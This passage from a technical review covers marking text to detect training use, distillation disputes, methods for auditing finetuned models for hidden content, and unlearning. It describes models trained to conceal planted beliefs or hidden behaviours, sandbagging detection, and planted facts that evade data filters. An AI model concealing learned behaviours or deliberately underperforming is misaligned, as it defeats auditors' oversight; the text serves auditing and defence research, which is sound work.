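Suppose that, over 400 documents, a model's perplexity is lower on the public version by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $t=-0.01/(0.1/20)=-2.0$, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.02. With 1,600 documents and the same average and standard deviation, $t$ would be −4 and the p-value about 0.00003. A difference too small to notice in any one document can therefore be strong evidence across a collection.

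Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP by continuing to pretrain a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens. The training text included marked versions of four sets of test questions, each of which appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. STAMP's p-values ranged from 0.000007 to 0.0007. Dataset inference, which pools membership scores over many documents, produced p-values below 0.05 on only two of the four sets, and ordinary membership tests were no better than guessing.

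The method gets much of its strength from comparing versions of the same document, because some documents are much easier to predict than others. Without this pairing, the p-values rose to between 0.02 and 0.14. Rephrasing documents without the green and red lists gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. The lists' slightly unusual word choices probably help because models memorise surprising text more readily.

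The private versions must also come from the same process as the public one. An earlier method compared human originals with machine rephrasings, but language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text whether or not they trained on it. Rastogi and colleagues found that a simple classifier based only on which words appeared could usually distinguish originals from rephrasings, but could not distinguish between rephrasings made with different keys.

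The researchers ran two checks for false alarms. They first tested a model that had not trained on the marked texts, and the p-values for six collections ranged from 0.21 to 0.55. They then tested a model that had trained on marked texts, using different texts marked with the same public keys. The p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, so the model had not simply learned to prefer one key's words.

In two further trials, the researchers added 500 marked abstracts of research papers and 44 marked newsletter posts to about 3.3 billion tokens of web text. The p-values were about three in a trillion for the abstracts and 0.002 for the posts. The researchers had trained this model themselves, so the trials did not detect use by an outside developer. The signal weakened as they added more unmarked text, though only slightly between four and six billion tokens. Commercial models train on about a thousand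 times more text. Larger models memorise more, which may compensate, but these experiments don't show whether it compensates enough.

### SPECTRA

STAMP requires the owner to store several private versions of every document and to control how a language model picks its words. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that needs neither. A language model writes ten ordinary paraphrases of a document. A second model, the scoring model, gives the original and each paraphrase a Min-K%++ score, which refines the Min-K test by adjusting for how predictable each token's context is. The owner publishes a paraphrase that scores close to the original, and keeps the original.

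To test a suspect model, the owner divides the paraphrase's score by the original's and compares this ratio with the one from the scoring model. The scores are negative and rise towards zero with training. If both texts scored −2.0 at first and training raised the paraphrase to −1.8, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.9. The owner then uses a paired t-test to check whether the ratios across the collection are lower in the suspect model.

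Shetty and colleagues continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on five billion tokens of general text plus a few hundred marked documents from each of four sources. The table shows the p-values before and after this training, along with those for their own run of STAMP.

| Source | SPECTRA, trained | SPECTRA, untrained | STAMP, trained | STAMP, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | $10^{-17}$ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
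| Wikipedia | $4\times10^{-19}$ | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Hacker News | $3\times10^{-60}$ | 0.59 | 0.0007 | 0.15 |
| Research papers | $2\times10^{-12}$ | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

SPECTRA detected the training far more clearly, and 100 to 150 documents were enough. STAMP did much worse than in Rastogi and colleagues' own experiments, perhaps partly because this model was less than half the size of theirs. Shetty and colleagues report that each collection made up less than 0.001% of the training text, but their token counts give about 0.003% for three of the four.

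The "untrained" columns show that at the usual threshold of 0.05, SPECTRA would have wrongly flagged the untrained model for three of the four collections. Shetty and colleagues instead use a threshold of 0.0001, which avoids false alarms on all four. But only a handful of trials support this threshold, because SPECTRA compares two different models whose ratios can differ for reasons unrelated to the marked text. When the researchers published a random paraphrase instead of one with a similar score, the test wrongly flagged the untrained model on Wikipedia even at the strict threshold. SPECTRA therefore provides less certainty about false alarms than a random mark, whose main attraction is that certainty.

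### Invented facts

STAMP and SPECTRA both need token probabilities. Cui and colleagues' marks are invented facts, which an owner can test simply by asking questions.

The method starts with a category, such as food. A language model invents a name for an item in that category and lists fifty plausible values for each of several attributes. Software draws one value from each list, and another model writes documents about the result. The main example is the Heritage Pie, a dessert from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. Four lists of fifty allow 6.25 million combinations, so a model is very unlikely to get all four values right by chance.

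If token probabilities are available, the owner compares the model's loss on the planted fact with its losses on 1,000 versions that have other randomly drawn attributes:

$$z=\frac{\text{loss on the planted fact}-\text{average loss on the others}}{\text{standard deviation of the others}}.$$

A $z$ below about −1.7 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

Cui and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch on 100 million tokens. With 256 planted documents, they could detect the mark at every document length they tried, and longer documents reached the detection threshold with fewer insertions. Facts with more attributes were easier to detect. Placing the passages inside other documents worked about as well as adding them separately. Unlike Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the mark weakened as the training text grew to a billion tokens.

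The largest test used OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The researchers trained it on another 100 million tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie, which gave a $z$ of −5.4. After finetuning on trivia questions, $z$ was still −4.6. When asked about the pie, the finetuned model named the right attribute 76.5% of the time.

The recall was strong, but the conditions favoured it. The planted documents made up roughly 0.5% of the additional text, about 500 times the share in Rastogi and colleagues' main experiment, and they appeared near the end of training. One pass over a set of trivia questions is also much milder than the training that turns a commercial model into an assistant.

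Invented facts survived filtering better than the other marks. A batch of 25 differently worded passages about the pie got past both standard filters that Cui and colleagues tried. Their purpose-built filter could not remove the passages without also discarding a large share of the ordinary text. But a developer who suspected a particular website could still search it for names that appear nowhere else.

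### What rewriting does to a mark

The main experiments on all three methods trained models on the marked text as the owner would publish it. Readers mostly have to infer what happens to the marks if a developer launders the text first.

Marks in a document's wording should fade when a model rewrites it. STAMP depends on the trained model preferring one set of near-synonyms to another, and rewriting replaces many of those words. SPECTRA has the same weakness, since a rewrite of the published paraphrase may resemble the private original as closely as it resembles the paraphrase. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) measured how much rewriting weakens a different watermark, which a language model adds to the text it generates. After another model paraphrased the marked texts, the test still detected 34.9% of those from one model and 57.0% of those from another. These figures are for detection in the texts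 themselves. A model trained on the paraphrases would presumably carry a fainter trace, though pooling thousands of documents might still reveal it.

Marks carried by a document's meaning are more likely to survive rewriting. Cui and colleagues compared identical copies of a passage about the pie with paraphrases, separately written documents, and documents in styles such as news articles and forum posts. More varied wording weakened the mark slightly, but the difference shrank as the number of documents grew. The researchers were varying their own marks, but someone laundering marked documents would vary the wording in a similar way. Graf and colleagues' results on planted claims also suggest that many invented facts would survive.

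Heavy rewriting might even strengthen such a mark. One memo with a false test town would probably leave no detectable trace in ordinary pretraining. But if a developer used EntiGraph to turn the memo into hundreds of texts, the town could be one of the entities, and the model would then train on many statements about it. A summary, however, might drop the town as a minor detail, and a summary of an article on valves could easily leave out a hidden passage about a pie.

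### The cost of publishing altered or false text

All these methods have to be applied before publication, so they cannot protect anything already published. They also require the owner to publish an altered version instead of the original.

Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge 40 rephrasings of their own abstracts. The researchers preferred 4 to the original, accepted 24 as they were, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to 1. They were stricter than GPT-4, which had rated 99% of a larger set as acceptable or better. SPECTRA's paraphrases sometimes lost the structure of Hacker News conversations. A novelist is unlikely to let a language model reword a book, and rewording a contract or a drug label could change what it requires.

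Publishing invented facts leaves the owner's wording unchanged but adds falsehoods. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding them on web pages where ordinary visitors cannot see them. They argue that any harm to data quality then falls only on scrapers that should not be taking the text. But the falsehoods can also reach people who use search engines or screen readers, which may pick up hidden text, and people who use a model trained on it. To a developer, a few hundred documents that teach a model something false look much like data poisoning.

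The harm an invented fact could do depends on the fact. Believing in the Heritage Pie is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an invented drug interaction could hurt a patient. Orrin could safely falsify the name of a test town but not the temperature at which a seal cracks. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with warning labels showed that labelling an invented fact as false does not reliably prevent a model from learning it.

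### Traces of a proprietary model's output

Companies that sell access to a language model can mark its answers the way STAMP marks documents. Their concern is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Distillation is common and legitimate, but many providers forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

If the provider's model favours green tokens, a model trained on its answers learns some of that preference. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) calls such traces "radioactivity", a term from earlier work by Sander and others. Anyone with the key can look for them by having the suspect model write new text and counting the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the suspect model writes 10,000 tokens. An unrelated model should produce about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation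 of 50 if the tokens count as independent. A count of 5,150 would be three standard deviations above that, and a count at least that high would occur by chance roughly once in 700 tests.

The test can be run without access to the suspect model's probabilities or training data. Paraphrasing the answers before training would weaken the trace. A positive result would also not show how the developer got the answers, since customers post many of them on public web pages.

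### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers

The best-documented dispute over distillation in 2026 relies on a different kind of evidence. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. It said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, information attached to requests, and shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other firms had observed the same activity.

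*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of extracting 28 million Claude responses. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and alleged that the company had used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It accused seven Chinese developers in all, and alleged that three of them had also fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, email addresses and company data.

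Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation when the Global Times, a Chinese state-affiliated newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. SenseTime was later among the seven companies that Anthropic accused.

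China's commerce ministry responded in September to similar allegations from US agencies, which had named six Chinese companies. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Critics of Anthropic can also point out that in September 2025 the company settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

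Anthropic's account details who sent the requests and how many there were. But Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. Its evidence is also much stronger on the collection of Claude's answers than on what happened to them afterwards. Anthropic did not report finding a watermark or any other trace of Claude in the weights of the accused models, and its figures do not show how much the answers improved those models. The evidence in a separate dispute appears thinner. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for American claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model.

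## Looking inside a model for content nobody has named

Extraction, membership inference and data watermarks all start with a text that somebody already suspects, and an auditor often has no such text. Suppose a distributor licenses a model that a supplier has finetuned to recommend industrial valves, and hires an auditor to find out what else the model learned. The auditor has the weights, and perhaps the model the supplier started from, but has never heard of Orrin Pumps' memo. Questioning the model would help only if a question happened to be about the K4.

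### The Activation Difference Lens

An auditor who has the model from both before and after finetuning can compare the two. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that a model finetuned on one subject carries traces of it even while processing unrelated text. The paper calls its method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

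The auditor runs both models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and records the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. If $h^{\text{new}}_{i,j}$ and $h^{\text{old}}_{i,j}$ are the two models' activations at token $j$ of text $i$, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{old}}_{i,j}\right).$$

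Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out. What remains is a shift that the finetuning causes whatever the text is about.

The next step is to translate this list of numbers into words. The auditor writes a prompt in which several words each appear twice, joined by an arrow, so that the model is likely to continue by repeating the last item. The auditor then replaces the last item's activations with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, which makes the model output words related to the difference. For a small Gemma model trained on the false cake-baking claims, the top words included "Culinary" and the Korean for "art" and "science". Across the kinds of model tested, 20 to 80% of the top twenty words were relevant to the training data.

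Finally, the auditor steers the finetuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations while it generates text, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model produced text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

### What an auditing agent made of it

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts through synthetic document finetuning, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered texts, could send five prompts to both the original and the finetuned model, and then described the purpose of the finetuning.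 Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, the description had to identify the right topic to score 2 and include specific claims, such as the oven temperature, to score higher.

The agent got at least the broad topic 91% of the time, against 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with fifty prompts. It scored a 4 or 5 for identifying details in 30% of cases, against 1% for the chat-only agent. The researchers count this as an improvement of over 30 times, but that ratio overstates the gain because the baseline is so low, and the agent still scored below 4 in most cases. With no prompts at all, it found the topic 82% of the time.

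The auditor doesn't need the exact model the supplier started from, either. Agents did about as well when the researchers compared a finetuned chat model with the version from before any chat training, because the final, narrow round of training outweighed all the changes from chat training.

### Why mixed training data hides the traces

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the finetuned model's activations that lay along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part of the earlier model's. This worsened predictions of the training documents in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them, as one would expect if the shift came from overfitting.

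The habit helps less when a model also trains on unrelated text. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added web pages. Even one page for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and at one page per document, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models mostly still learned the false facts, although one small Llama model learned them less well.

This is a serious limit on ADL because the training mixtures that defeat it are common. Slocum and colleagues mix in one web page per document, and replay often adds about 10% general text. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training leaves little or no trace. The 91% was therefore measured on models that are unusually easy to read, and an auditor should expect to do worse on a commercial model.

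The type of data in the mixture matters as well as the amount. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that adding chat data only partly removes the traces, and that it made the activations of cake-baking models look less natural. Chat data may do little to correct a habit that shows up on web text. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which trained the same harmless quirks into models by several different methods, likewise found that a test model's readability depends strongly on how it was trained.

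### Comparing outputs instead of activations

Two methods from 2026 compare the models' predictions and do better than ADL. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 tokens, it lists the 100 possible next tokens whose scores finetuning raised most, then counts how many lists each token appears on. "Cake" may never be a likely next word in a news report, but if its score rises slightly at thousands of points, the count will show it. Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every mixture of documents and web pages tested, up to two web pages per document, and agents that used its lists also did better.

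Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to accept 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model had then been trained to conceal that it accepted these claims. The top words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another claim. At least a third of the 52 claims had a related word on the list. Words for colours appeared only when the reference text included Spanish, because the claim about colours concerned answers in Spanish.

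The researchers had a list of the claims to check against, which an auditor would not have, so the result looks more useful than it would be in an audit. "Chocolate" is a good clue, but "Math", "Tech" and "population" also counted as matches, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out the claims from those words.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recover the claims themselves. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, has the finetuned model write freely from an almost empty opening, such as "The" or "In", without the formatting that marks a conversation. At each step it chooses the next token $x$ with a probability proportional to

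$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)^{1+\beta}}{p_{\text{old}}(x)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is normally 1. Say the finetuned model gives "cake" and "year" a probability of 0.05 each, while the earlier model gave "cake" 0.01 and "year" 0.05. The formula gives 0.25 for "cake" and 0.05 for "year", so "cake" becomes five times as likely. A further rule excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which keeps the text from turning into nonsense.

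The researchers applied this to the 20 false-fact models that Minder and colleagues had used, and an agent summarised fifty of the resulting texts for each model. For 16 models, the summary averaged at least 4 out of 5, a grade that required two or more exact names, numbers or mechanisms. ADL averaged 2.42 under the same grading. On the smaller models, the new method took 17 seconds and ADL took 48 minutes. All 20 models were narrowly trained, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method works on models trained on mixed data.

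The texts also kept mentioning a fictional Dr Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an expert on Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused the name, putting it in between a quarter and just over half of the documents for four of the five claims. Finding such a character gives an auditor good evidence that the training text was machine-written. But the method can also exaggerate small details. Dr Rodriguez appeared in only 0.5% of the cake documents but in 49% of the texts recovered from the cake models.

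### Truth probes

Once a claim has surfaced, the auditor may want to know whether the model treats it as true. A truth probe is a simple classifier that tries to answer this from activations. It learns a weight for each activation, collected in a vector $w$, and a constant $b$, then calculates

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ holds the activations at the end of a statement. Slocum and colleagues trained probes of this kind on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied them to statements about the planted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the planted version as true and the real fact as false. An auditor who used an ordinary truth probe to look for lies would therefore pass most of them.

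In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction in the activations separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. They included the planted truths so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising material from generated documents.

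These probes exposed most of the falsehoods, but they missed every false claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. These claims are the plausible ones, the kind a forger would presumably choose.

Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the strict probes was partly detecting how normal or hypothetical a statement seemed, so it may have been responding to the surprised tone of the generated documents. Probes can also fail when the format changes. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on chat.

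A more basic problem for this auditor is that a probe can't find claims, because it requires a statement to test. The strict version also requires a set of planted facts whose truth is already known. A probe can still help sort claims that another method has found.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Another approach is to have the finetuned model describe in plain language what it learned. Models do this badly without help. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of finetuned copies of one model, each with a known topic hidden behind a numeric code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter to make any of these copies name its topic when asked. On 100 copies not used in training, the answers from two small models averaged about 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with about 1.2 without the adapter.

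Goel and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the memo. Each copy trained on 100 machine-written news stories based on one headline, which never appeared in them as a sentence. A new adapter recovered the headlines with average scores of 4.2 and 4.6. But the topic adapter scored barely above 1 on headlines, and the headline adapter did no better on topics. They also trained an adapter to report the codes that triggered the hidden topics, and it got none of the 100 right.

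*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter on hundreds of models with a wider range of behaviours. It tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and are trained not to admit them. An auditing agent with the adapter included the right behaviour among ten guesses 59% of the time. The next best tool reached 53%, and the best earlier tool that examined a model's internals reached 44%. The adapter also got the model with 52 false claims to state 16 of them outright, compared with only two before. Diff Mining found words for about as many of the claims, but a stated claim is much more useful to an auditor than a word.

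These adapters also produce many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached theirs to the unmodified starting model, the model often described behaviours from the adapter's training that it did not have. In another test, they looked for models that deliberately underperform. Something like this behaviour was described in 33.0% of answers from two models that had it and 15.8% of answers from similar models that did not. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

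### The Imprint Reader and the empty update

In *Imprint Reader* (September 2026), Chen, Lin and Shao set the harder task of recovering any fact from a weight update without a hint about its subject. For each of 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B on eight question-and-answer pairs. They used a fact only if the model could answer questions about it after training but not before. For each item $k$, they kept only the change in the weights, $\Delta_k$.

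The Reader is another copy of Qwen3-14B, with weights $\theta$. In each training step, software adds one of the changes to the Reader's weights, asks a general question $m$, such as what the latest update taught, and calculates the loss on a correct description:

$$-\ln p(\text{description of }k\mid m,\ \theta+\Delta_k).$$

It then removes $\Delta_k$ and adjusts only $\theta$. The question never mentions the subject, so the Reader can get the answer only from the change.

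A reader trained only on updates that contain something learns to always report something. This probably explains much of what went wrong with the earlier adapters on the unmodified model. Chen and colleagues therefore made a quarter of the training examples controls, half of which added no change and half of which added random numbers. The correct answer for both was that there was nothing to describe. Any change disturbs a model somewhat, so without the random updates the Reader could learn to treat every disturbance as a sign of new knowledge.

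The researchers then tested 100 unseen facts and 100 unseen behaviours, with 100 attempts at each. They got at least one complete and correct description for 2 of the facts and 16 of the behaviours. With only two successes, the true rate for facts could be well under 1% or as high as 7%. A grader who had the answers picked out the successes, but an auditor would not have them and so could not tell which of the 100 descriptions, if any, was right.

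The Reader still picks up a real signal. In a separate check, the correct description had a lower loss with the matching update attached than with another item's update, by an average of 0.1255 per token. At that average, a 20-token description is about 12 times as probable with the matching update. The Reader might therefore be more useful for comparing existing suspicions about what a model contains than for producing new ones.

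Chen and colleagues report that the loss on the controls fell quickly during training, but they don't report how often the Reader produces false descriptions for updates with nothing in them. Random numbers are also an easy control, whereas harmless finetuning on customer service conversations changes the weights in an orderly way. An auditor would need to know what description the Reader produces for such a change.

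### Access, findings and false alarms

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it has revealed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations from both models | Usually the topic, sometimes the claim | Unknown, since every graded model had something to find |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores from both models | Words linked to topics and hidden claims | Unknown, and some words are too general to use |
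| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | Next-token probabilities from both models | Specific claims, names and numbers | Can exaggerate incidental details |
| Truth probes | Activations from one model, and a statement to test | Whether a claim resembles known truths | May react to unusual style; plausible falsehoods pass |
| Introspection adapters | The finetuned weights, and an adapter made for the same starting model | Behaviours, including concealed ones | Frequent |
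| Imprint Reader | The change in the weights, and a Reader made for the same starting model | Some behaviours, very few facts | Trained to avoid them, but no rate reported |

The success rates behind this table can't be ranked against each other. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes this point about ADL and Watch the Weights, a method that finds the main directions in which finetuning changed the weights and flags any input whose activations line up unusually well with them. ADL gets one grade per model for an agent's description. Watch the Weights gets a detection rate for individual inputs at a fixed false-alarm rate, which suits a search for backdoors. Unlike ADL's grade, this measure lets an auditor see how often a clean case would be wrongly flagged.

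Most of these methods also need an earlier model. If the memo entered the weights during pretraining, there may be no version from just before then outside the developer's files. Introspection adapters can sometimes work without one. In two tests of Shenoy and colleagues' adapters, 22 and 26% of answers described a hidden behaviour when it came from later finetuning. The figures were 8 and 10% when the starting model already had the behaviour.

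An auditor who has both models could start by comparing their outputs, which takes little compute. If "valve", "seal" and "June" kept coming up, that would prove nothing about Orrin, but the auditor would know what to ask about next.

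## Unlearning: training a model to lose chosen content

Suppose the auditor finds the K4 memo by asking about valves, and the supplier agrees to remove it from the model. If there is no adapter to detach, the supplier could retrain the model without the memo, but for a large model that costs far too much to repeat for every complaint. The supplier can instead try unlearning, which usually means training the existing model a little further so that it loses the content.

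### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set $D_f$, which should be removed, and a retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining on $D_r$ alone. Because training involves chance, this means that any given set of weights must be as likely after unlearning as after retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), points out that matching the retrained model on a list of test prompts does not meet this standard. Approximate unlearning requires only that the model behave much like the retrained one, and this is the aim of nearly all unlearning work on large language models.

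By either definition, a model that only refuses to discuss the K4 has not unlearned the memo, because a model never trained on the memo would answer a question about the date with a guess or "I don't know."

Most methods train the weights $\theta$ to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(\theta;D_f)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_r).$$

The forget term falls as the model loses the content of the forget set. The retain term rises if the model gets worse at other text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. Running through all of $D_r$ again is infeasible, so in practice the retain set is a small sample or a substitute such as encyclopedia articles.

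### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\text{average of }\ln p_\theta(x)\text{ over the texts }x\text{ in }D_f.$$

Minimising it makes the forget texts less and less probable. Researchers call this gradient ascent, because it climbs the loss that training descended.

Gradient ascent wrecks models because its updates do not fade once the model has lost the chosen text. A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, training pushes its score with a force proportional to $1-p$. Ordinary training pushes the score up, so the force fades as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent pushes the score down, so the force grows from 0.1 at $p=0.9$ to 0.99 at $p=0.01$ and is strongest on text that the model has already lost.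 The model uses the same weights for all other text, so these continued updates damage its performance there too.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Negative Preference Optimization* using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They finetuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. When they targeted 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. With 5%, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. An operator could stop early, but the best stopping point varied between cases with no clear pattern.

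### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. Let $r=p_\theta(x)/p_0(x)$ be the probability of a forget text now, divided by its probability in that copy. The new forget term is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\text{average of }\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

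where $\beta$ is a constant that the operator chooses. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each text:

$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $r=1$, so $W=1$ and the two methods update the model equally strongly. As the text becomes less likely, $W$ shrinks. If $\beta=0.1$ and a passage has become $10^{10}$ times less likely than at the start, then $r^{\beta}=(10^{-10})^{0.1}=0.1$ and $W=0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18. If $\beta$ were close to zero, $W$ would stay near 1 and NPO would behave almost like gradient ascent.

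Unlearning can make a passage $10^{10}$ times less likely without removing it from the model, because the probabilities of the passage's tokens multiply. Suppose the passage has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90% at first. If each probability falls to about 57%, the whole passage becomes $10^{10}$ times less likely. A model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would then almost never produce the whole passage. But every correct token would still be the most likely one, so a model set to always choose the most likely token would produce the passage in full. Real unlearning affects tokens less evenly than this example assumes.

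In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Only versions of NPO passed the test for forgetting 5% of the invented authors, and only NPO with a retain term passed at 10% while keeping the model useful. The test is lenient because a method passes if a statistical comparison fails to distinguish its model from a retrained one at the 5% significance level, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

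Raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both usefulness and forgetting, but raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. Their unlearned models gave fluent wrong answers about the forgotten authors. After similar treatment, a model might tell a distributor that the K4 will end in March. That would protect Orrin's secret, but inventing details about a real person after a privacy request would create a new problem.

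### Scrambling activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations and leaves its output probabilities alone. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which set out to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer while the model processes $x$, and $M_0(x)$ those of the original model. RMU uses

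$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}=\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2 \text{ for } x \text{ in } D_f,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert M_\theta(x)-M_0(x)\rVert^2 \text{ for } x \text{ in } D_r.$$

Here $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. When the model processes a text like those in the forget set, its activations at that layer move towards $c\,u$, so the later layers receive no meaningful input. On retained text, the second term keeps the activations where they were. An early form of the method instead pushed activations in the direction that separates a prompt about being a novice from one about being an expert.

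*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied both RMU and NPO to Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. Before unlearning, Zephyr correctly answered 63.9% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. RMU lowered this score to 32.3%, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%. NPO lowered the hazardous-biology score further, to 26.0%, but the general-knowledge score fell to 44.4%.

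A model unlearned with RMU behaves differently from one that never learned the subject. Wang and colleagues gave an unlearned model the start of a passage about using modified viruses to deliver vaccines, and it continued with line breaks and punctuation marks. A model that had never been trained on virology would have written something readable. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU scrambles activations indiscriminately, which is a problem where dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap.

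### When the owner has the original and the model learned from rewrites

All these methods need a forget set, which the standard definition takes from the training data. If a developer trained only on fifty documents that a language model wrote from Orrin's memo, the memo itself was never in the training data, and retraining without it would change nothing. Under the standard definition, the forget set has to be the fifty documents, which Orrin doesn't have. If the developer kept them, they are the obvious choice. If it deleted them or won't admit that they exist, someone has to build the forget set from the memo.

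Gradient ascent on the memo would at first push mostly against wording that the model never learned. The push on each word is one minus its probability. The model has learned the date, so "June" might have a probability of 0.9 and get a push of only 0.1. It has never processed the memo's phrasing, so an unexpected word with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95. NPO has the same bias because it multiplies the push on the whole text by one weight. RMU might do better because it doesn't depend on token probabilities.

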